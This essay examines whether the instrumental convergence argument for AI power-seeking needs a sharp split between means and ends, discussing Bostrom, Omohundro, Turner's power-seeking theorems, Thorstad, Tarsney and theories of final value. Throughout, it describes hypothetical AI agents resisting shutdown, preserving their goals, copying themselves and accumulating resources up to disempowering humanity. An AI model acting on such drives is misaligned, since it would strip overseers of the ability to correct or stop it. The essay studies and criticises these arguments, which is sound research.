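# Does the Instrumental Convergence Argument Need a Sharp Split Between Means and Ends?

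## The convergence argument and the ways value theorists divide means from ends

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election can both use money, allies and good information. The idea became prominent in discussions of artificial intelligence, where researchers use it to argue that a highly capable AI system might seek power almost regardless of its goal.

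People usually state the convergence argument as though an agent values each thing either as an end, for its own sake, or as a mere means, only for what it brings about. Many philosophers who study value reject this division. They point out that people value some things for their own sake because of their origins, their connections to other things, or even their usefulness. Whether the argument still works for agents who value things in these ways depends on what it assumes about means and ends.

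### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defended two claims about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Such machines seem hopeless to predict, but the instrumental convergence thesis offers a partial remedy. Bostrom argues that certain things make success more likely for agents with all sorts of final goals, in all sorts of circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals can therefore still predict something about its behaviour.

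Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone feels a drive to do it, but in a modern society it prevents trouble that would interfere with many other plans.

Self-preservation is a central example for artificial agents. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future will often achieve more of it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no final value on its own survival. An agent is also more likely to go on serving its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from altering them, though an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals is more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little need to keep any particular copy running, provided that something continues to pursue the goal.

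Matter, energy, space and time are resources that can serve almost any goal once the technology is good enough. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as the space its home planet occupies. Even this agent would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to build computers to work out better uses for the region and defences to protect it.

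All of this holds only under certain conditions. An agent that can't gather resources easily may find that more of them aren't worth the effort, and an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have taken everything. Greater intelligence is also on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and it too can take more resources than it is worth. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

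Bostrom credits the pioneering work to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had already argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. The accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist any attempt to switch it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources regardless of whom it hurts.

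Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of these means are kinds of power, because a surviving agent can still act on its goals, and resources and information let it do so more effectively. Power in this sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether through resources, influence or continuing to operate, and it need not involve ruling over anyone.

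Bostrom also shows why it matters whether an agent values something only as a means. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It will treat people well as long as that is the best way to get more digits. If circumstances change so that destroying humanity would yield more digits, it will stop treating people well at once, because the digits were its only reason to do so. An agent that also cared about people for their own sake would still have a reason to treat them well.

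### Why agents do not pursue everything that would help them

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk tend to blur:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
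- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would mean the permanent and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

Thorstad observes that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then argue or assume that Goal Pursuit follows. He uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he might occasionally compromise on these, he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

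The step from pursuing power to causing a catastrophe is even larger. Thorstad wants his salary every month, which is already a mild way of pursuing power, but far fewer people pursue great power at serious expense to others. Almost nobody tries to take permanent control of humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

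A defender of the thesis could reply that the bank example depends on a misleading way of counting goals. If everything Thorstad cares about, including fairness and the law, goes into one overall ranking of outcomes, then robbing the bank no longer advances his goal, and Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit differ little. The reply works, but once "the goal" includes everything the agent cares about, nobody can tell whether seizing power would advance it without first finding out what the agent cares about. The thesis was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

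*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal that fixes all its instrumental goals, whereas evolved creatures have many values and must compromise among them. It also claims that any truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible. That is a much stronger claim, and it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a very intelligent agent with one very simple goal. Thorstad stays honest because some of his values count against robbing the bank. Having many values would not be enough to restrain him, since someone with ten goals that money would serve has more reason to rob the bank than someone with one.

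Goal Realization has better support than the other two claims, but the results are mixed. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems supporting it for a particular class of learning agents. Tarsney uses a more general framework and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim about power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random, and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

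Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Roughly, to promote a value is to make its realisation more likely or greater. Bostrom's wording, about increasing chances, suits a goal that an agent either reaches or misses, but needs some adjustment for a goal that the agent can always achieve more of. People also respond to what they value in ways that do not look like promotion, such as cherishing an heirloom or respecting a friend's refusal. An agent that responds to its ends in these ways may have less use for power than one that wants as much of something as it can get.

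### Two distinctions that people run together

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers often treat two separate distinctions as one. The ordinary vocabulary of means and ends obscures the difference.

One distinction concerns how people value a thing. It has *final* value for them if they value it for its own sake, as an end, and *instrumental* value if they value it because it helps to bring about something else of value. Korsgaard gives tools, money and chores as standard examples of instrumental value, in a passage that Pakaluk (2007) quotes in *Distinguished Distinctions*.

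The other distinction concerns where the value comes from. A thing has *intrinsic* value if its value depends only on its internal properties, and *extrinsic* value if its value depends on its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives being round as an example of an internal property and being loved as an example of a relational one.

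Value as an end is easily confused with intrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its properties in itself. In 1903, the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. If a thing's value depends on what it leads to, it fails the test, so the test seems to pick out everything that is good as an end. But it also excludes things whose value depends on their history or their owner, and those need not be means to anything. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, report that moral philosophers traditionally saw no real difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the properties it has in itself.

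Suppose that a painting is good only because people enjoy looking at it. Its goodness is then extrinsic, and anyone who confuses "extrinsic" with "instrumental" must conclude that the painting is a mere means to enjoyment. Korsgaard rejects that conclusion. A person who loves a painting may want the painting itself and have no interest in swapping it for a pill that produces the same enjoyment.

Taken separately, the two distinctions allow four combinations.

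| How someone values it | Where its value comes from | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| For its own sake (final) | Its internal properties (intrinsic) | The pleasure of a warm bath |
| For its own sake (final) | Its relations to other things (extrinsic) | A keepsake from a dead friend |
| For what it brings about (instrumental) | Its internal properties (intrinsic) | A person whom a schemer treats as a tool |
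| For what it brings about (instrumental) | Its relations to other things (extrinsic) | A bus ticket |

The keepsake is an example of the combination that the traditional view leaves out. According to *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a memento connects its owner to someone the owner cares about, and the owner values that connection in its own right. The example of the schemer is adapted from the philosopher Rae Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), which describes someone who treats a person merely as a means to his plans. His attitude toward her is instrumental even though her value is intrinsic.

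Langton also found a case that fits nowhere in the table. Rudolph values his wedding ring only because of his marriage, so he does not value it for its own sake. He does not value it as a means either, since he is not after any effect that the ring produces. He values it derivatively, which means he values it because of its link to something else he values. Valuing a thing as a means is one kind of derivative valuing, and Rudolph's attitude to his ring is another. It can be hard to tell the ring from the keepsake, because the difference depends largely on whether the owner has come to care about the object itself or still cares only about what it stands for, and the owner may not know.

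The convergence argument predicts an agent's behaviour from what the agent values, whether or not those things deserve it. Langton points out that value and valuing can occur separately, since penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew about it, and a child can love a tattered teddy bear that has no value. Korsgaard's distinctions therefore have to be restated as claims about attitudes. An agent gives something *relational final value* if it wants the thing for its own sake because of the thing's relation to other things, such as its history or rarity. Such an agent will turn down a perfect copy. An agent gives something *conditional final value* if it wants the thing for its own sake only while some condition holds. In Korsgaard's example of a mink coat, the condition is that the coat is useful.

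The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Bostrom writes that an agent may not care "intrinsically" about its survival, meaning for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows tradition in using "intrinsic" for the same idea, but warns that the word should not settle what final value depends on. Writers on AI alignment often say "terminal" where Korsgaard would say "final".

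### Four readings of a sharp split

When someone says that the convergence argument needs a sharp split between means and ends, they could mean at least four things.

They could mean *exclusive labels*, the view that each thing an agent values is either an end or a means, but never both. This is untrue of people. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake includes life, knowledge, freedom, security and power, nearly all of which would also appear on a list of convergent means. The pragmatist John Dewey went further and argued that what is an end in one context is a means in another, so no timeless list of ends is possible. Bostrom does not rely on exclusive labels. He remarks that humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival, and he never suggests that this makes survival less useful to them.

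A second possibility is *intrinsic ends*, the view that agents value their ends only for the ends' internal properties. This is the traditional view that Korsgaard attacked, applied to an agent's psychology. It fits an agent that wants as many objects of a certain shape as possible, but not someone who treasures a dead friend's watch and would not care about an identical one from a shop.

*Outcome-only evaluation* is the assumption that an agent ranks outcomes without regard to how it reached them. Tarsney's model includes a similar assumption. An agent's final goals are a ranking of final outcomes, and at each choice the agent takes the option with the best expected result, whatever its past choices were. How much this rules out depends on what counts as part of an outcome. A candidate who cares only about outcomes has no preference between winning an election honestly and winning it by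 fraud if both count as the same outcome, but she can prefer one and still fit the model if they count as different outcomes. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, allows the finer description, since it lets one judge terminal value by looking at the history up to some point. The assumption therefore rules something out only if there is a limit on how much of the history counts as part of the outcome.

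Finally, a sharp split might mean *fixed ends*, the assumption that pursuing the means does not change the ends. This assumption can fail, as when a politician seeks office to pass one law and ten years later mainly wants to stay in office. Bostrom expects artificial agents to have fixed ends because they have reason to preserve their goals, though he lists situations in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. It is less clear how much the rest of his argument depends on fixed ends. An agent whose ends drift will probably still have a use for resources afterwards, but it has less reason to gather them now for a later self that will use them for something else.

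These assumptions are largely independent. A collector who wants only original prints violates the assumption of intrinsic ends, but she may still rank outcomes without caring how she got the prints, and her taste may never change. An objection can therefore defeat the argument for some kinds of agents but not others.

A machine that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, fits all four assumptions about as well as any agent could. The other agents below each drop one or more of them. In every case, we ask whether power still helps the agent get what it values, whether the agent would pursue power, and how much it would want.

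The questions correspond to Thorstad's three claims, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another, as with a man who could use the bank's money but doesn't take it. The question of quantity is the easiest to misjudge, because an agent with a modest goal may still seek a great deal. Bostrom's agent, whose goals concern only a single small region, would still take the rest of the universe if doing so took little enough effort and didn't conflict with anything else it valued.

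## A paperclip maximiser: what the argument assumes about ends

A paperclip maximiser values wire, electricity, factories and its own survival only so far as they lead to more paperclips. It would melt down its last factory if doing so added one paperclip to the final total.

The convergence argument works well for this machine. Power would help it make paperclips, and it cares about nothing that would hold it back. It would also want a great deal of power, because one more paperclip is always an improvement. But the machine has all four features of a sharp split between means and ends, and the argument may not need all four. We can find out which ones matter by changing them one at a time and checking whether the argument still implies that the machine will seek power. This requires a version of the argument precise enough to show its assumptions.

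### States, rewards and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues worked out such a version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS). Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. Later rewards can count for less, because the model multiplies a reward that is *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

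A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Its value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward multiplied by how often the policy brings the agent there, with later visits given less weight. An optimal policy has the highest value. Turner and colleagues use an agent with an optimal policy as a stand-in for a highly intelligent one.

In the main example, the agent stands at a junction. It can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a state that represents shutdown, and it can't come back from any of the three. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can settle for good. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can settle in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

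Turner and colleagues measure the agent's power in a given state by working out how well it could do from there under each possible reward function, then taking the average:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the best total the agent can achieve starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

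Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two places, and the better of two rewards averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent that starts in the place where it can settle has power 7/12.

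These averages depend on which reward functions one expects. Someone certain that the agent gets rewards only for being off would have to conclude that shutdown gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore state their results for "most" reward functions in a special sense. A reward function can be permuted by reassigning its numbers to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as oppose it.

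The proof that going right tends to be optimal works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, exchanging the rewards in the left-hand room with those of the matching places on the right makes right strictly better, because the agent can do on the right everything that it could do on the left. Every permutation that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. Because the right-hand room has an extra place to settle, some permutations that favour right have no partner, so more permutations favour right than left.

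A similar result applies to shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the long run matters to them. Under most reward functions, any particular resting place is worse than some other place to end up. Since an agent can never leave the shutdown state, it tends to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while avoiding the ghost leaves thousands of possible futures open. Avoiding the ghost is better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

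Turner and colleagues show that this is not true by definition, since seeking power can be a detour. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3, yet when rewards are drawn at random, going north-east is optimal two times out of three. The two measures can differ because power is an average, which reflects how much better one route can be, while the chance that a route is optimal depends only on how often it is the better one.

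The definition also credits agents with options they could never find. Someone buying a lottery ticket has an available policy that picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, based on the best policy the agent knows about. They also warn that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real agents can't observe the whole state of the world.

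### What the rewards leave out

None of these proofs depends on why a state has its reward. The same rewards could describe a machine that values paperclips for their shape or one that values them because its inventor did.

The argument therefore doesn't require each thing to be only a means or only an end. Suppose the machine comes to value its oldest factory for its own sake while still using it to make paperclips, so that the factory is both. In the model, every state where the factory is standing gets some extra reward. This gives another reward function, and the theorems cover all reward functions. The machine might behave differently in some situations, for instance by not melting the factory down for wire, but the swap between left and right works exactly as before.

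The argument also doesn't need to assume that ends are intrinsic. A machine that wanted only paperclips bent from its inventor's own wire would care where they came from. The model can handle this as long as it distinguishes a state with the inventor's wire from a state with wire from a shop.

The assumption that ends stay fixed is harder to drop. The model's reward function stays constant, and Tarsney likewise assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. If the paperclip maximiser were going to lose interest in paperclips next week, the best policy by today's rewards would not describe what it does after that.

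That leaves outcome-only evaluation. In the model, rewards attach only to states, not to actions, and this matters a great deal.

### Counting outcomes and counting actions

Suppose a machine can either shut itself down and make nothing, or stay on and make one item, which can be a paperclip, a staple or a pin. An observer who has no idea what the machine wants might treat the utilities of these four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. An outcome's utility is a number for how strongly the machine prefers it, and a continuous distribution makes ties unlikely enough to ignore. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require staying on, so the machine stays on with probability 3/4.

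Counting permutations gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome the machine can reach only by staying on, so the probability that staying on is best is 3/4. That probability becomes 1 if the observer learns that the machine wants paperclips, and 0 if it wants an empty bench.

Now suppose that utility attaches to sequences of actions. The machine first chooses whether to stay on, then sends one of three commands, for a paperclip, a staple or a pin. Shutting down cuts the power to its arm but leaves its controller running, so it can still send any of the commands, but they have no effect. There are six possible sequences, and three of them begin with staying on. If their utilities are independent draws as before, the machine stays on with probability 3/6, or one half, so an observer can't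 predict its choice better than chance.

The machine has the same abilities in both cases, but its utility function can now assign different values to three idle sequences that all leave the same empty bench. If shutdown also stopped the controller, there would be only one idle sequence and the probability would return to 3/4. Attaching utility to actions therefore removes the prediction completely only if the agent can act in as many ways after shutdown as it could have without it.

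The difference is much larger in a longer day. Suppose the machine makes its choice about shutdown and then sends nine commands in a row.

| What the utility attaches to | Possibilities if it stays on | Possibilities if it shuts down | Chance that it stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last item made | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Everything made, in order | 19,683 | 1 | 19,683/19,684 |
| Every command sent, whether or not it works | 19,683 | 19,683 | 1/2 |

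An agent that cares about the history of what it makes is more predictable than one that cares only about how things end up, because staying on gives it far more histories to choose from. The prediction that it will stay on fails only when its utility depends on the commands themselves, regardless of their effects.

For every utility function over commands that favours staying on, there is a matching one that favours shutdown. We can construct it by swapping the utilities of the sequences that begin with staying on with those of the matching sequences that begin with shutdown. Equally many of these functions therefore favour each option, and an agent with randomly chosen utilities of this kind would appear to act at random.

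The convergence argument is therefore compatible with an agent's ends including the past. But it requires the agent to rate many different ways of acting as equally good because they make the same difference to the world. The paperclip maximiser meets this requirement, since it doesn't care which commands it sends as long as the paperclips appear.

Many agents would presumably care both about results and about what they do to get them. Tarsney suggests that such agents might still choose power more often than not, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it. The workshop example partly supports this. In the single-item day, let each of the four utilities be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the machine be equally likely to like or dislike the act of staying on. If this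 extra preference is worth half a unit, the chance that the machine stays on falls from 3/4 to 5/8. If it is worth a full unit, the chance falls to 1/2, because the preference then outweighs any difference between the outcomes.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

If utility can attach to anything at all, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to any history in which the creature makes exactly the movements it actually makes in each situation, and 0 to every other history.

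Coherence arguments are supposed to show that any agent that avoids wasting its opportunities will act as though it were maximising expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an airline passenger prefers the window seat to the aisle seat, the aisle seat to the middle seat, and the middle seat to the window seat. He would pay a little for each swap and end up in his original seat with less money. Some people conclude from these arguments that very capable agents will have goals in the ordinary sense, and so will seek power.

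Rohin Shah, who also worked on the power theorems, objected to that last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals.

Describing the twitching creature as a utility maximiser doesn't predict its behaviour, because its utility function was derived from that behaviour. If it had twitched differently, the same method would have produced a different function, and the creature would still have been a perfect maximiser. Nobody could use the function to predict the next twitch without already knowing what it would be. Prediction is possible only if there is some limit on what the utility function can distinguish. A paperclip maximiser's function is very strictly limited,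 since it distinguishes outcomes only by the number of paperclips.

A machine that wants to twitch as many times as possible over the next thousand years would benefit from spare parts and a secure power supply, because its goal is a result that it can achieve more or less of. A creature whose utility function merely encodes its pattern of twitching has no use for spare parts, because collecting them would depart from that pattern.

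Both *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* and AI Impacts accept that Shah has found a gap in the logic, but think that coherence is still related to goal-directed behaviour. There is a good reason to think so, but it comes from how AI systems are trained rather than from the theory of rational choice. The passenger loses only if he cares about where he sits and how much money he has left. If he enjoys changing seats, he has spent his money well. Coherence doesn't tell him which of these to care about. But a developer who trains a system by scoring its results will tend to get a system that behaves as though results matter, and such a system does lose if it keeps returning to where it started.

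### Objections to the permutations

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he denies that they support the claim that artificial agents will seek power on a catastrophic scale. One of his objections is that the proofs mainly concern avoiding shutdown. That explains why a system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. Power in this sense is also harmless in itself, since even an agent that wants to save the whales would want to be in a better position to do so.

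Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad replies that keeping one's options open is very different from taking everything. Gallow's model also shows a bias towards preserving options, but Gallow doubts that disempowering people would preserve options, partly because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

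Thorstad's more ingenious objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any of these states, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the workshop, replacing the one empty bench with nine dreams would cut the chance of staying on from 3/4 to 3/12.

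This creates a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy safety measure, because they could teach every dangerous agent about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead realise that the dreams are much the same and value them about equally, then the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown relied on that number.

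A defender can agree that the dreams are much the same and still rescue part of the argument. No difference between the dreams could matter to a goal about the outside world, just as the idle commands in the workshop all leave an empty bench. For an agent with such a goal, Dreamland is a single outcome however many states it contains, while the outside world contains many outcomes. It is reasonable to assume that a machine built to make paperclips or run a company has a goal of this kind. But that is an assumption about the agent's ends, and the argument was supposed to work for an observer who knew almost nothing about them.

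Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose an agent in the two-room example values shutdown at 3, two places in the left-hand room at 2 each, two places in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations.

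Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, 18 of the 24 permutations of his values rank one of the three crimes first. Nobody would conclude from this that he has a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to become one.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They acknowledge that some permutations may be far more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. But they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Many permutations are also very strange goals. Permuting the paperclip maximiser's utilities would probably produce a machine that assigns high utility to having exactly 4,012 paperclips, middling utility to having 4,013 and very low utility to having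 4,014. Nobody would try to train a machine to have that goal, and it's hard to see how anyone would do it by accident.

But discarding the strange goals doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe. Thorstad thinks that even with flawed training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning, a superintelligent system would reliably conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. This requires the system to care about what it learns about morality, and the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

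### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney wrote partly in response to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper in which Thorstad examined these theorems. Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree, where some branches are their own choices and others are chance events, until they reach one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

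There are several ways to define "wider" precisely. In the simplest, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Every agent will like the larger set at least as much, since it can still choose anything in the smaller one. This holds for the agent's actual values, so the objection about permutations does not apply.

A more demanding comparison requires the larger set of options to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants to make more likely, it can make a little more likely than the smaller set allows. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to meeting this condition. When the condition is met, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the larger set, and will even take some small risk to get it.

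Tarsney uses these comparisons to support some of the traditional examples. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Real choices are rarely this simple, since almost everything an agent does closes off some possibility. Under a more flexible comparison, one position counts as more powerful than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, much as the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room. This comparison ranks more pairs of options, but its predictions are weaker.

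In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If you swap the labels A and B, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus another. Yet an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals should think up and down equally likely, with or without the extra lottery.

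Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can solve this problem. Suppose the observer treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Then any ranking of all possible positions will sometimes fail to predict which of two positions the agent is more likely to choose.

The proof involves two kinds of influence. Suppose a company is about to send an employee to one of ten cities at random. She can either veto one city, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9, or favour one city, giving it a probability of 3/12 and the other nine 1/12 each. If she dreads one city and likes the rest equally, she should use the veto, which removes all the risk. If she longs for one city and cares nothing for the others, she should favour it, which gives her a 1/4 chance of going there instead of 1/9. Neither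 option gives her more power in a sense that would predict her choice, so to predict it her boss would need to know whether she is easy or hard to please.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could have higher expected utility for any agent. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Where many powerful agents hold each other in check, the theory predicts much less, because pursuing power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life.

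Someone can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but they would all give way if anyone suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

All these comparisons depend on when two outcomes count as the same. If an outcome includes a full record of the agent's actions, two different choices can never lead to the same outcome, so no choice can offer everything that another does. The comparisons that worked without counting permutations then can't rank any choices. Tarsney accepts that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are divided finely enough. For example, a candidate who took over the electoral commission could give herself any number of votes, but she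 could no longer win honestly.

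## Princess Diana's dress and an untouched wilderness: final value that depends on relations

The paperclip maximiser cares about the shape of its wire and not where the wire came from, but people often care about a thing's origin. A museum that had paid for a dress Princess Diana wore would not accept an identical one from the same dressmaker. The dress has relational final value for anyone who wants it for its own sake because it was hers.

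The power theorems can describe someone who treasures Princess Diana's dress only by assigning numbers to states of the world. Some philosophers deny that such a person is valuing a state of the world. If they are right, the convergence argument may not apply to that person, or to an artificial agent that values things in the same way.

### The dress, the wilderness and the stamp

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen try to show that something can have final value without having intrinsic value. They share this conclusion with Korsgaard but reject her argument for it, which was that a thing's value can come from outside it, for instance from people's desires. They think "come from" is ambiguous. A chess move is legal because of the move itself and the position on the board, but these make it legal only because people have agreed on the rules. Similarly, people's desires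 might make a seashell valuable, even though people want it only for its shape and colour. Its value would then depend on people and still be intrinsic, because people value it only for its internal features.

A real counterexample must be something people value for its relation to something else. Diana's dress seems to qualify, since its admirers treasure it because it belonged to her. One could object that they want it only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may have caused the attitude without making it instrumental. (A man who took up the piano to impress someone may now love playing for its own sake.) They compare the dress to a wilderness that keeps its value for people who could never visit it and so can't be using it to make contact with anything.

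In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) had used wilderness to argue that a thing's relations to other things can give it non-instrumental value. He was answering an argument that rarity has no place in environmental ethics, because environmental ethics is about the intrinsic value of natural things and rarity depends on other things not existing. O'Neill points out that "intrinsic" has two meanings in this argument, first "not instrumental" and then "due to internal properties". When John Muir opposed the damming of the Hetch Hetchy valley, he said that wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work. Being untouched by humans is a relation to humans, but it doesn't make the valley useful to them. O'Neill says the land has this value "in virtue of our absence". A person can even want rainforests to go on existing after humans have died out.

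Monroe Beardsley was more cautious about a similar example in 1965, a rare stamp that is valuable because of its rarity and not for the sake of anything else. He would not say that the stamp was valuable for its own sake, because the post office could take away its value without altering it, by printing a few hundred million more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this assumes the point in dispute, namely that a thing can be valuable for its own sake only because of properties it would keep whatever happened to other things.

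The US Post Office had done something similar three years earlier. Time's *Hobbies Oh Dag Poor Dag* reports that Leonard Sherman, a jewellery salesman, bought a sheet of 50 four-cent stamps commemorating the UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld and found that the yellow background was upside down. He thought the sheet was worth more than $500,000. The Postmaster General then ordered 400,000 more stamps with the same mistake. Brown University Library's *"Errors" and "Freaks" in United States postage stamp production* explains that he did not want to produce a rarity. The new printing left Sherman's stamps worth little more than four cents each, although the stamps themselves had not changed.

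Beardsley was therefore right that rarity can easily disappear. But Sherman did not lose final value, since he had planned to use the money from a sale to put his five sons through college. A collector who loved the stamp for its rarity would have lost what he loved about it even if he had never meant to sell.

It may be silly to value a stamp for its own sake because it is rare. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman asks why rarity should give a stamp this kind of value when usefulness for sending letters does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry but don't answer it. The worry doesn't affect the convergence argument, because a collector who values the stamp for its own sake will act accordingly whether or not he is right to value it that way.

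### Could the dress have only sentimental value?

Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the dress can't have final value on any of the three accounts philosophers have used to defend such examples, and that neither can two other well-known examples, Abraham Lincoln's pen and Korsgaard's mink coat. On the first account, a thing has final value only if its value doesn't derive from the value of something else. On the second, the thing must deserve to be cared about for its own sake, and on the third, it must add directly to the value of the world.

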